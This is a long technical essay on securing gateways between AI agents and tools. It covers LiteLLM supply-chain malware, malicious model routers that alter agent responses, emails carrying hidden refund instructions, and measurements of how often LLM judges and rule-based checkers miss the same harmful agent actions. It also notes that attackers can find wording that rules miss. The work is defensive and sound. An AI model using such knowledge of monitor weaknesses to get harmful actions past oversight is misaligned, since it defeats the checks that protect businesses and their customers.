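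The malicious version 1.107.0 was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC, according to times from LiteLLM reported by Help Net Security, and Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. That count excludes the official Docker images, which were unaffected in March but this time also carried the malware, from 11:46 to 14:20. Customers on the private enterprise release were unaffected.

The malware again ran whenever Python started. It collected credentials for the main cloud services, logins saved in browsers, and the login files of coding agents such as Codex and Claude. It also tried to read the table where a LiteLLM gateway stores its providers' keys. The security firm Socket cautions that the malware's code shows what the attackers wanted but doesn't prove that they succeeded in any particular case. About four and a half hours after the first data left victims' machines, Wiz observed the attackers testing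 stolen AWS credentials and checking which AI models they could use with them. By then, a company still deciding whether to replace its keys was probably too late.

Signatures didn't help customers either, because the signature correctly confirmed that LiteLLM's pipeline had produced the files. However, the image's build records named the source as "Berri-AI/litellm", while the real project is "BerriAI/litellm". A customer's software could have caught the extra hyphen by comparing the recorded source with the expected one before installing anything.

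### When the gateway's operator is dishonest

An attacker who controls a breached model gateway can get its keys and also read and change everything that passes between the agent and the provider, because the gateway receives each request in readable form and opens a second encrypted connection to the provider. The agent can't reliably detect changes, because providers generally don't sign their answers in a form that its software could check.

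Some businesses sell access to models through such gateways, which they call routers. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how often routers misbehave, using 28 they bought access to from online shops and 400 free ones from public communities. One paid router and eight free ones inserted malicious code into the answers they passed back, and two used conditions that made the behaviour harder to detect in testing. Seventeen routers used AWS credentials that the researchers had planted in requests as bait, and one took cryptocurrency from a planted wallet.

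Nine of 428 routers is about 2 percent, and seventeen is about 4 percent. These rates describe cheap resellers and free services, so they can't be applied to a gateway that a company runs itself or buys from an established supplier. They are also minimums, since a router that misbehaves only with valuable customers could have handled the researchers' traffic normally.

Liu and colleagues also studied how an honest router can become dangerous, for example by buying model access from a bad supplier or running on poorly secured software. They set up poorly secured decoy routers and watched strangers send work through them. The traffic included 440 sessions of the coding agent Codex, which contained 99 credentials. In 401 of those sessions, the agent acted without asking a person for approval, so it could have acted on an altered response immediately.

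This is a reason for the retailer to keep the tool gateway separate from any outside model router. Suppose a malicious router changes Model A's proposed refund from $38 to $3,800. The separate tool gateway would still compare the amount with the order total and refuse the refund. That check would not catch a refund of the right size for the wrong customer's order, and the router would still have read every complaint that passed through it.

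### Hiding the traffic from the operator

Special hardware can limit what a router's operator can see. Some processors offer a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose memory nobody else on the machine can normally read, including the administrator. The router runs inside this area, and protection from the operator works in four steps:

1. When the router starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of the code it has loaded.
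2. The processor signs the fingerprint with a key that its manufacturer vouches for.
3. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of a version that somebody has examined.
4. If they match, it opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area.

Engineers call this procedure remote attestation. The operator can still see who connects, when, how much data passes and which provider the router contacts, but not the prompts, the answers or the customer's keys. If the examined code forwards answers unchanged, the customer also has good reason to believe the router does so.

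The protection depends on the approved fingerprint belonging to good code. If the retailer had run LiteLLM 1.107.0 in such hardware and accepted any release with a valid signature, attestation would have correctly confirmed that the malicious version was running. The model provider at the other end also still reads the text unless its systems have similar protection. Another problem is that the operator often has physical access to the machine. TEE.fail showed in 2025 that someone who can attach equipment to a server's memory can extract secrets from Intel's and AMD's protected areas, including keys used for attestation. Attested hardware is therefore a large improvement for a company worried about a curious employee at its supplier, but it offers much less protection against a supplier willing to open the server.

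### Refusing requests or letting them through

In an outage, the gateway's checks stop, though nobody has stolen anything. Suppose the retailer's only gateway goes down for three hours on a busy afternoon. The table shows what would happen to four requests if the gateway failed closed or open.

| Request during the outage | Fail-closed | Fail-open |
|---|---|---|
| A $38 refund for the broken kettle | The customer waits, or a clerk pays her by hand | The refund goes out immediately |
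| A refund of $3,800 because the model misplaced the decimal point | The request waits, and the gateway refuses it later | The money goes out unless the payment company objects |
| Six refunds that a stranger's email told the agent to make | None goes out | All six go out, and none counts toward the daily limit |
| An email thread for Model B to summarise | The clerk reads the thread | The thread leaves the company without a search for card numbers |

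At the retailer's limit of twenty refunds an hour, failing closed delays at most sixty legitimate refunds, and clerks can make the urgent ones themselves. The loss is easy to estimate in advance. Failing open removes the hourly limit, the $2,000 daily limit and the comparison with the order, so the possible loss depends on the payment company's own limits and on who notices first. It also gives attackers a reason to crash the gateway. If the gateway fails closed, crashing it can still interrupt the business, which is serious for a retailer in December, but attackers get no money from it.

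Failing open when the whole gateway is down also requires a bypass. For refunds, this means giving the agent its own payment key. Because that key also works when the gateway is up, the retailer gives up complete mediation all year to keep paying refunds during a few hours of outage. A key that works only during an outage avoids this, but another system then has to detect when an outage has begun, and attackers can try to fool it.

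The case for failing closed is weaker where a refusal does harm. If the agent cancels an order and the gateway stops before the refund, the customer has neither the goods nor the money. A warning about a dangerous product should probably go out even if nobody can check its wording. So the retailer would do better to decide for each tool whether it fails open or closed. Refunds and customer data would fail closed, while a lookup of public opening hours could go ahead unchecked. The retailer can only do this if the component that holds requests is still running but has lost contact with its rules. When the whole gateway is down, every tool behind it fails in the same way.

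When a gateway comes back after a crash, an agent may repeat an action that already went through. If the gateway crashes after forwarding the kettle refund but before recording it, the agent gets no answer. It tries again when the gateway returns, and the customer is refunded twice, for a total of $76. The usual protection is to give each refund a unique number and have the payment company ignore requests with a number it has already processed. This works only if the agent's software reuses the same number when it retries.

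### Identical copies and one bad file

Running three replicas would protect the retailer from an outage caused by a broken machine, but many large outages have other causes. On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare, whose network carries and filters traffic for a large share of the world's websites, lost service on most of its machines at once, even though they were spread around the world.

According to Cloudflare's report on the outage, one of the company's filters uses a learned model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model needs a file that lists its input features, and Cloudflare generated a new one every five minutes and sent it to every machine. That morning, engineers changed the permissions on a database, which caused the query that produced the file to return duplicate rows and doubled the file's size. The filtering software had room for 200 features, far above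 the 60 or so it normally used, but the new file exceeded that limit. The software couldn't handle this, so it crashed and returned errors to visitors.

Trouble began at about 11:20 UTC. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and everything was back to normal at 17:06. The cause was hard to find because the engineers were updating the database cluster part by part. Each new file could be good or bad depending on which part handled the query, so the network recovered and failed again every few minutes. Cloudflare's staff first suspected an attack.

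Some customers were still on an older version of the filtering software. The same file didn't crash that version, but it left the software unable to compute bot scores, so every request got a zero. Customers whose rules blocked low-scoring requests therefore blocked human visitors too, while customers who didn't use the score noticed nothing. A second program with different code can limit the damage from a shared fault, but here it produced wrong scores instead of errors, and those can be harder to notice.

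A faulty refund rule could stop all three of the retailer's replicas in the same way. Sending new rules to one replica first and watching it for ten minutes would limit the damage, as would keeping the last working file and returning to it when a new one fails to load. Cloudflare similarly promised to check files that its own systems generate as strictly as files from customers, and to add more switches for turning off single features. Staged updates are slower, though. Cloudflare refreshed its file every five minutes because bots change their behaviour quickly, and a retailer that has just discovered a fraud wants its new rule on every replica immediately.

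Two LiteLLM outages show that replicas can also fail together because of something they all depend on. In April, several customers' databases briefly stopped responding. LiteLLM's reconnection code then froze the whole gateway process, typically for 30 to 120 seconds. Kubernetes, which many companies use to supervise their servers, regularly checks whether each program is responding. The frozen gateways failed these checks, so Kubernetes killed and restarted them, and a short database problem became a complete gateway outage.

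The September outage required two failures at once. A customer's model provider kept failing, so the gateway kept retrying, and Redis, a shared data store, was unreachable. A recent change meant to hide credentials in the gateway's internal records made the record of failed attempts roughly double in size with each retry. One process reached 61 gigabytes of memory, and the operating system killed dozens of processes in two waves. LiteLLM had merged a fix on 3 September but left it out of the stable version it released two days later. The customer's traffic triggered the bug on 7 September.

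### What a second model provider repairs

The retries in September were part of failover, a feature meant to make a gateway more dependable. With failover, a model gateway can hold keys to several providers and send a request to another when the first one fails or is too busy. Companies often sell the same model through more than one channel. Anthropic's Claude models, for instance, are available from Anthropic and through Amazon's Bedrock service. If one channel has an outage, the retailer's agent can get the same model from the other and keep working, usually without the clerk noticing.

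Failover happens behind the gateway, so it doesn't help when the gateway is down. It also works better for new tasks than for tasks in progress. In February, LiteLLM found that some conversations failed completely when it spread their requests across different OpenAI or Azure accounts. OpenAI returns some of its models' reasoning in encrypted form and ties it to the account that made the request, so another account can't continue from it. The first request in a conversation always succeeded, and only later requests that contained the encrypted reasoning failed.

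Switching to a different model is a larger change. If the retailer sends long email threads to Model A when Model B is down, it still gets a summary, though probably a more expensive one. But customers' names and addresses go to a different company, and the privacy rules have to allow this before the outage. A replacement for Model A would also plan the work differently, and it might follow a hidden instruction in an email that Model A would have ignored.

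Failover between providers does not help if the model itself is withdrawn, as happened with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. LiteLLM announced support for it on 10 June 2026, and users lost access later that month. No provider still offered the model, so a gateway could only send the same prompt to a different one. This kept an application running, but a company that had chosen Fable 5 for work that other models did badly could no longer do that work as well. The best preparation for a withdrawal is to test a substitute on the company's own tasks while the preferred model is still available.

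Failover also makes a breach more damaging, because each extra provider adds another key to the gateway, and an intruder could steal all of them.

### What separate credentials would have contained

The obvious remedy is to divide the keys between gateways. Suppose the retailer has one gateway for models, holding the two providers' keys, and another for refunds, holding the payment key. If an attacker used the second of Check Point's flaws against the model gateway, the retailer would lose provider keys and perhaps receive a large bill, but the attacker would not get the payment key, because it was never on that machine.

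Many companies don't have this division, because LiteLLM can handle models, tools and agents together. An attacker who takes over such a gateway can reach the administrator's key, the database password, every configured provider key and the credentials for tools, according to Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* (2026). LiteLLM encrypts the provider keys in its database, but the decryption key is on the same server.

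Separate credentials would have done less against the two malicious releases. If both of the retailer's gateways ran LiteLLM and installed 1.107.0, the attacker would have obtained the keys from both. The keys also have to be kept separate outside the gateways, because the malware searched developers' computers and build systems too. One engineer's laptop with the passwords for both gateways would give the attacker access to both.

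Running the refund gateway on different software would have protected its key, and so would delaying updates. PyPI recommends setting installers to ignore any version less than three days old. Both malicious releases disappeared from PyPI in under three hours, so a company with this setting would have installed neither. But a fix for a flaw like Check Point's would also arrive three days late unless the company exempted security updates.

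Short-lived credentials are another partial protection. The attackers began testing stolen AWS credentials after about four and a half hours, so a credential that expired after one hour would have been useless by then. He and Yu's mediator obtains such credentials for each approved change. However, keys to model providers usually last until somebody cancels them, and malware that stays on the machine can collect the next short-lived credential.

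An attacker who breaches the model gateway could still read customers' emails and change Model A's answers. They could also propose a $38 refund for a real order, and the refund gateway would probably approve it. But dividing the keys limits the attacker to refunds that pass the retailer's rules, with at most twenty an hour and $2,000 a day.

LiteLLM's own October breach is the clearest example of how a narrower credential can limit an attack. The agent platform only needed permission to propose code changes, but its token had owner rights to everything. If the token had been limited to proposals, the attacker would probably have got no further than the platform, even though the master key still worked 136 days after it leaked.

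## How do errors and outages combine across several gateways?

Suppose the retailer's support, finance and fraud teams each run a gateway that can check refunds. Each gateway misses 10 percent of harmful requests, blocks 3 percent of legitimate ones, and is down 0.1 percent of the time, or almost nine hours a year. A gateway that is down refuses everything. Assume for now that the failures are independent, so a failure at one gateway doesn't change the chance of a failure at another. The rates are invented, but any small rates would give the same pattern.

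| Approvals needed | Harmful requests missed | Legitimate requests blocked | Time out of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gateway only | 10% | 3% | 0.1% |
| All three must approve | 0.1% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Any one may approve, and the agent may try each | 27.1% | 0.0027% | One part in a billion |
| Two of three must approve | 2.8% | 0.26% | 0.0003% |

When all three gateways must approve, a harmful refund goes out only if every gateway misses it, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. A legitimate refund goes out only if no gateway blocks it, which has a probability of 0.97³, or 0.913, so the gateways block 8.7 percent of legitimate refunds. All three must also be running, so the system is out of service 1 − 0.999³, or about 0.3 percent, of the time, which is about 26 hours a year.

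If any one of the three gateways can approve a refund, they stop a harmful one only when all three catch it. The probability of that is 0.9³ = 0.729, so 27.1 percent of harmful refunds go out. A legitimate refund fails only if all three gateways block it (0.03³), and service stops only when all three are down at once (0.001³, or about 0.03 seconds a year). If a load balancer instead sends each refund to one gateway and its verdict is final, 10 percent of harmful refunds go out and 3 percent of legitimate ones are blocked, as with a single gateway.

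Under the two-of-three rule, a harmful refund goes out if exactly two gateways miss it, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do. The probability is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. The same formula gives the false alarm rate with 0.03 in place of 0.1, and the outage rate with 0.001, which is about 95 seconds a year. This rule beats a single gateway in every column, but something has to count the votes. If the payment company doesn't, the retailer needs a component that counts them and holds the refund credential. If that component is down 0.1 percent of the time, refunds are unavailable for at least that long, however many gateways vote.

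The value of the extra approvals also depends on how rare harmful requests are. If ten refunds in 10,000 are harmful, one gateway lets one of them through and blocks about 300 legitimate refunds. Three gateways in series almost always stop all ten, but they block about 870 legitimate refunds. If each blocked refund takes $2 of a clerk's time, stopping the one extra harmful refund costs about $1,150. That is far too much for a refund on a kettle, but it could be reasonable for a $3,800 refund.

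### Why a spare and an extra check are opposites

Redundancy can mean a spare component or an extra check. A spare gateway improves availability because it can approve a refund when another gateway can't. An extra check improves security because it can refuse a refund that another gateway would approve. Every rule about approvals therefore trades availability against security. Yang (2026) makes the same point about errors in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, a study of checks on agents' actions: a stack misses a harmful action only if every layer misses it, but any one layer can raise a false alarm.

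Safety engineers often choose the extra check. Swedish State Railways had two programs control signals around Gothenburg, and the lights turned red if the programs disagreed (Knight and Leveson, 1986, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity*, by Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky, describes nuclear plants where parallel channels each read the plant's data and any one of them can trigger a shutdown. Both designs rely on a stopped train or reactor being safer than one that runs when it shouldn't. The same reasoning favoured failing closed for refunds.

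Replicas avoid the trade-off because the added machines all give the same verdict. Misses stay at 10 percent and false alarms at 3 percent, and if machine failures are independent, all three copies are down only one billionth of the time. Partitioned gateways don't reduce misses either, because each request passes through only one of them. A task that needs the tools behind all three stops whenever any one gateway is down.

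The retailer could also keep its gateways in series and let refunds skip any gateway that is down. This raises the average miss rate only from 0.1 to 0.103 percent, but the rate is 1 percent while one gateway is down and 10 percent while two are down. An attacker who can crash gateways can send the harmful refund during an outage, when the miss rate is higher.

### When gateways miss the same requests

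The assumption of independence does a lot of work in these figures. If a harmful refund gets past the support gateway because the attacker wrote a convincing complaint, the same complaint may convince the finance gateway. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact rate at which two checkers miss the same request:

> P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

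Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses. ρ is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the two checkers miss exactly the same requests. The formula comes from scoring each miss as 1 and each catch as 0. Both checkers miss a request when the product of their scores is 1, so the rate at which both miss is the average of that product. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, and the covariance is ρ times the product of the two standard deviations. A score that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)).

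For two gateways that each miss 10 percent, the formula reduces to 0.01 + 0.09ρ. With ρ = 0.43, the median Yang measured between pairs of AI judges, they miss 4.9 percent together instead of 1 percent. Out of 1,000 harmful refunds, the support gateway misses 100. The finance gateway catches 51 of those, compared with 90 if its errors were independent. It is still worth having because it cuts the losses by about half, but a company that multiplied the two miss rates would underestimate the remaining losses by a factor of almost five.

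Correlation has the opposite effect on false alarms. Two independent gateways in series, each with a 3 percent false alarm rate, block 5.9 percent of legitimate refunds. If their false alarms also had a correlation of 0.43, the total would fall to 4.7 percent because the gateways would often block the same refunds. With alternative gateways, correlation reduces the number of improper refunds that get through, because an agent that retries a refused refund at another gateway is more likely to be refused again. As the correlation rises, every arrangement behaves more like a single gateway.

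A moderate correlation can hide complete overlap when the miss rates differ. Yang gives the highest value that ρ can reach, for p₁ no larger than p₂:

> ρ(max) = √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁)))

If two gateways miss 10 and 30 percent of harmful requests, the correlation between their misses can be at most 0.51. At that value, the weaker gateway misses everything the stronger one misses, so adding it stops no further harmful requests. Someone who knew only the correlation might conclude that the weaker gateway helped.

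The formula also assumes that both checkers receive the same request. In practice, an earlier gateway may mask card numbers or rewrite a field, so the next one checks different text. Alotaibi and Ahmed combined the separate false-refusal rates of seven safeguards for a language model and predicted an overall rate of 60 percent, but the assembled stack's rate was 83 percent. They also predicted too few misses in every comparison precise enough to show whether the prediction was too high or too low.

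### One cause for several outages

For outages, reliability engineers often use the beta factor (β), the probability that the cause of one component's failure takes the others down too. Suppose β is 10 percent for the retailer's three alternative gateways, and each is down 0.1 percent of the time. A shared cause then stops all three for 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 of the time, or 53 minutes a year. Independent failures of all three at once add less than a tenth of a second a year. Total downtime is therefore about 100,000 times the figure in the table, and a fourth gateway would hardly reduce it. The retailer would do better to find what the three have in common, such as a rules service, a database or the expiry date of their security certificates.

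Yellman (2006) divides related failures into cascading failures, where one failure induces another, and failures that share an external cause. At the retailer, a cascade could start when the support gateway crashes and its traffic overloads the finance gateway. Spare capacity would prevent that, but it wouldn't help if both gateways relied on the same database and it failed.

No company could confirm the one-in-a-billion figure by watching its gateways, since it amounts to one second of outage in about 32 years. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli likewise argue that no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently at such high reliability, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to make it an axiom.

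### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

An obvious way to avoid shared faults is to have different people write each gateway. In N-version programming, several programs written separately from the same specification run in parallel, and the majority decides the result. Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently.

Knight and Leveson asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to write programs from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to read simulated radar echoes, check fifteen geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately and were told not to discuss the project, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers ran the 27 programs on a million random cases and compared 241 results per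 case with those of an older, heavily tested program.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on only about 126 cases.

Every common fault in the preliminary analysis appeared at both universities, so the programmers had not copied from one another. One Virginia program and one Irvine program failed together on 325 cases. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in mathematics but not with the computer's limited precision. Several checked whether three points lay on a line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line.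 About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

These were small programs, between 327 and 1,004 lines, for one problem with a lot of geometry. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than it would be if versions failed independently. They didn't claim that it never works or that their result extended to all software. They also cite a report of common faults in about half of Europe's working redundant software systems, so the problem was not confined to students. The same thing could happen at the retailer if three teams each wrote a rule that compares a refund with the order total, and all forgot to subtract an earlier partial refund.

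Cost used to discourage companies from writing several versions of the same program, since three versions cost about three times as much as one. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (The Shape of Code, 2026) reports that language models have made extra versions much cheaper and that people have started to experiment with them again. If one model writes all three gateways, though, I would not expect them to share fewer mistakes than the programs written by Knight and Leveson's students.

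### Why hard requests defeat everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained how programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Some inputs are simply harder than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a program fails on input x, if someone picks the program at random from all those that developers might write. Two programs picked independently both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives:

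> P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is how often the programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose every possible gateway always catches the same four fifths of harmful refunds and has an even chance of catching each of the rest. Each gateway then misses 10 percent, as before. Two in series miss a quarter of the hard fifth, or 5 percent of all harmful refunds, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.44. Three in series miss 2.5 percent, 25 times the figure in the table. The two-of-three rule misses 10 percent, the same as a single gateway, because at least two of the three gateways miss a hard refund half the time.

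Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to programs built by different methods. An input that is hard for method A may be easy for method B, so each method gets its own difficulty function:

> P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance can be negative, and then fewer harmful refunds get past both programs than if the two were independent. For example, gateway A might compare amounts with orders and miss only some refunds to the wrong customer, while gateway B checks identities and misses only some refunds of the wrong amount. If no harmful refund is hard for both to catch, none gets past both. So the retailer should look for gateways with different weaknesses, and hiring a second team to write the same check is a poor way to get them.

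Testing can undo some of this difference. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike. If the retailer tunes all its gateways on the same collection of past attacks, they may still miss the same attacks. It is hard to establish how much diversity helps in a particular system. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini found clear evidence that diversity improves reliability over a single version, but no agreement on the size of the improvement.

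### Can extra guards reduce security?

After September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan described three ways that more guards could make the sites less secure.

In a common-mode error, a single fault defeats every component. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints Sagan's illustration, in which 40 percent of aircraft engine failures also destroy the other engines, for instance by fire. If each engine has a small probability p of failing, the risk of a crash is p with one engine, about 0.8p with two and about 1.2p with three. The risk rises with the third engine because it is another engine that can catch fire. When the redundant components are guards, the equivalent is an insider who helps the attackers.

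Sagan also describes social shirking, where people take less care because they expect others to do the work, and overcompensation, where people take more risks because they feel protected. His example of overcompensation is the launch of the space shuttle Challenger. Managers who had wanted to postpone it changed their minds after an official reminded them that the rocket joint had a backup seal, but the cold weakened both seals.

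If an attacker has a 1 percent chance of breaching each of three gateways in a year, the chance of breaching at least one is about 3 percent, and one is enough to read customers' messages. What the attacker can do with refunds depends on how many gateways must approve them. Suppose the breached gateway approves everything and the other two each miss 10 percent of harmful refunds independently. Harmful refunds then go out 1 percent of the time if all three must approve, 19 percent if two must, and always if any one may. Even the 1 percent assumes that the breach stays at one gateway. Software is also subject to common-mode errors, which defeat several safeguards at once, as when stolen tokens satisfied LiteLLM's two-person approval.

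Shirking applies less directly to gateways. Sagan noted that mechanical components are unaware of each other, and a rule-based gateway doesn't become careless because another one follows it. The people who maintain it might, however. For example, the finance team might stop updating its gateway's rules because the fraud team has a gateway too. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) accordingly treats common-mode failure as a technical problem and the other two as psychological ones.

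Any company that adds a gateway risks overcompensating. Suppose the retailer adds a second one with ρ = 0.43 and then feels safe enough to raise its refund limit from $100 to $500. An attacker who always asks for the maximum used to get an average of $10 per attempt, and now gets about $24. Norman adds that dedicated workers defeat security measures that get in their way. A support team that has to handle 8.7 percent of legitimate refunds by hand might well find an old payment key and bypass all three gateways.

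The size of these effects is much less certain than their existence. Sagan assumed that a lone guard is 75 percent effective and that each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, which makes a force of six useless. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, instead multiplied each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for every guard added, which makes six guards about 91 percent effective together. Nobody had public data to choose between the two assumptions. Bunn also pointed out that a larger force makes a two-person rule possible, and that one traitor matters less among twenty guards than among five. Yellman thought that Sagan had overemphasised the pitfalls. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, simulated all three mechanisms and found that common-mode error made security fall as the force grew, while shirking mainly wasted guards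 and worsened that effect. But the simulation was built largely on Sagan's hypotheses, so it can't show how strong these effects are in reality.

Bunn recommended collecting data from exercises in which mock attackers try to break into a plant. Gateways are easier to test. The retailer can send 1,000 known harmful refunds through copies of the support and finance gateways that aren't connected to the payment system. The support gateway should miss about 100. If the finance gateway misses about ten of those, multiplying the miss rates is a fair approximation. If it misses about 50, the two gateways share most of the weakness described above. The result holds only for attacks like those in the sample, so the retailer would also need people to look for new attacks that get past both gateways.

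## Do AI-based checkers make the same mistakes?

Two language models that check the same requests tend to miss the same harmful ones, even when the models come from different companies. A language model and a set of written rules overlap much less in what they miss, at least on the kinds of action the rules were written for. Yang measured both pairings on agents' actions. Larger studies of language models answering test questions also find shared mistakes but differ on their cause.

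### One layer of rules and four judges

Yang's test set holds 1,119 actions that an agent might propose, such as shell commands and changes to cloud systems. A checker should block 560 of them, allow 379 and give a warning for the other 180. Yang left the warning cases out of both error rates.

The rule-based checker had 174 rules, each a pattern to look for in the action's text. The four learned checkers, or judges, were three of Anthropic's Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They received each action's tool, content and parameters, and answered allow, warn, block or review. "Review" passes the decision to a person. Yang hid the written description of each action from the judges because, for 126 of the harmful actions, it contained a word that revealed the answer.

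Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the harmful actions (10.5 percent). They missed 29 of the same actions (5.2 percent), compared with about 6 (1.1 percent) if their errors had been independent. The rules missed more harmful actions than either model (13.4 percent), but the rules and Opus missed only 7 of the same actions (1.3 percent), compared with about 8 if their errors had been independent. Of the 59 harmful actions Opus missed, Haiku caught 30 and the rules caught 52.

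Misses were significantly correlated in all six pairs of judges, but in none of the four pairs that combined a judge with the rules.

### How many independent layers is that?

Yang converts these results into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of independent, equally accurate checkers that would together miss as much as the real ones do. If P is the share of harmful actions that every checker misses, and g is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates, the number is:

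> n = ln P / ln g

If k checkers are independent, P = gᵏ, so n = ln P / ln g = k. For Haiku and Opus, P is 29/560 and g is 59/560, so n = −2.96 / −2.25 = 1.32. The second judge therefore added about a third of what an independent layer would have added.

Two checkers with exactly the same misses would score 1. If one is more accurate, the lowest possible score is above 1, because g is then worse than the better checker's miss rate. In the full test set this minimum was mostly close to 1, so the figures below can be read with little adjustment for it.

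| Checkers | Layers if "review" counts as a miss | Layers if "review" counts as a catch |
|---|---|---|
| Any two judges | 1.22 to 1.44 | 1.21 to 1.57 |
| Three Claude judges | 1.46 | 1.47 |
| All four judges | 1.65 | 1.79 |
| Rules and one judge | 1.86 to 2.09 | 1.80 to 2.13 |
| Rules and all four judges | 2.77 | 2.25 |

The last row is a rough estimate, because only two harmful actions got past all five checkers. Four judges from two companies were equivalent to fewer layers than the rules combined with a single judge. Changing the supplier added very little independence. Yang also tested a judge from a third company, DeepSeek, on two of the three collections that make up the test set. With "review" counted as a miss, pairing it with any of the other judges was equivalent to between 1.26 and 1.34 layers, compared with 1.83 when it was paired with the rules.

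### Is it a catch if a person has to decide?

The table needs two columns because a "review" verdict neither allows an action nor permanently blocks it. If the retailer's gateway holds the refund for a clerk, who refuses it, the judge has helped to catch it. If no clerk is available and the refund goes ahead, the judge has missed it.

GPT-5.5 chose "review" for 47 of the 560 harmful actions, compared with 2, 12 and 17 for the other judges and 3 for the rules. Under lenient scoring, which counts reviews as catches, GPT-5.5 missed 1.4 percent of the harmful actions and looked far more accurate than the rest. Under strict scoring, which counts them as misses, it missed 9.8 percent, which is ordinary for this group. The scoring also changes how many layers a pair of judges counts as, because it determines whether reviews can be shared misses. GPT-5.5 and Sonnet both missed 5 actions under lenient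 scoring and 32 under strict scoring, and together they counted as 1.57 layers under the first and 1.44 under the second.

Five of Yang's conclusions reversed when the scoring changed, and each time the lenient scoring favoured the judge that deferred most. The right scoring depends on how carefully people review the deferred cases, and the study can't settle this because it had no human reviewers. If reviewers approve every case without reading it, all the deferrals should count as misses.

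### Why a checker's own accuracy is a poor guide

If reviews count as misses, the three Claude judges together missed 32 harmful actions. Adding GPT-5.5 caught 13 of them, and adding the rules caught 28. On their own, the rules missed more harmful actions than GPT-5.5 did (13.9 percent versus 9.8 percent), but they helped more here because their misses overlapped less with those of the Claude judges.

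Making a checker more accurate doesn't necessarily help either. Yang added a pack of rules for cloud systems, which cut the rules' own miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 percent. When three judges were already checking, the improved rules caught no more of the leftover actions than the old ones had, because the judges had already stopped the extra harmful actions they caught. A crude blocklist of 50 patterns missed 85.7 percent of harmful actions, but still caught two or three that had got past each group of three judges.

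If a supplier says its checker catches 95 percent of improper refunds, the retailer therefore learns little about how many more refunds the checker would stop. The joint test on known harmful refunds, described earlier, would measure that number.

### False alarms moved more than misses

Opus raised a false alarm on 16 of the 379 harmless actions, Haiku on 18 and Sonnet on 4. Yang then repeated the test with an older version of Sonnet, which raised a false alarm on 76, or 20 percent. An earlier collection, recorded under that same older version, had 6 false alarms. The two collections presented the actions to the model differently, which may be enough to explain the gap. The split between rules and judges on misses hardly changed between collections, so it seems more reliable than any single checker's error rate.

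One judge, DeepSeek, did raise some of the same false alarms as the rules. Each objected to 17 of 246 harmless actions, and 6 of those were the same, when chance would give about one. All six were ordinary commands for networks, monitoring or software builds that look like theft or probing. The other four judges each shared at most one false alarm with the rules. Yang says six cases are too few to rely on. If every action had to pass both DeepSeek and the rules, the overlap would reduce the number of harmless actions blocked from about 33 to 28.

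### How far do Yang's results carry?

People and language models wrote the test actions, and no attacker adapted to the checkers. This matters most for the rules, because someone who knows them can look for wording that no pattern matches. If they find it, the rules add nothing, however independent they were in the test. Yang warns against treating a score near 2 as protection against an attack aimed at what both checkers miss.

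The rules also did well mainly on collections that Yang's project had used to improve them. The project had tuned the rules on one collection and added rules to cover gaps that another exposed, and the rules missed about 6 percent of the harmful actions in each. On a third collection, of 189 actions dealing with cloud accounts, databases and similar systems, they missed 46 of the 87 harmful ones, or 52.9 percent. A checker with that miss rate lets through about half of whatever a second checker misses, even if their errors are completely independent.

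Yang also ran the rules and the Claude judges on risky shell scripts from another team, and every checker missed more than half of them. On these scripts, the mistakes of the rules and a judge were about midway between independent and completely overlapping. Pairing the rules with a judge still worked better than pairing two judges, but by a smaller margin. In the main test, Yang detected no correlation between the rules and the judges, but a stricter test could not establish that they were nearly independent. The results also call for caution because Yang built the rule-based checker and a provider answered many of the Opus requests with a different version from the one requested.

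The retailer's most useful rule compares the refund with the order total rather than searching text for patterns. Yang did not test this kind of rule. I expect its errors to overlap even less with a judge's, because it uses a record that the judge may never see.

### Different companies, same wrong answers

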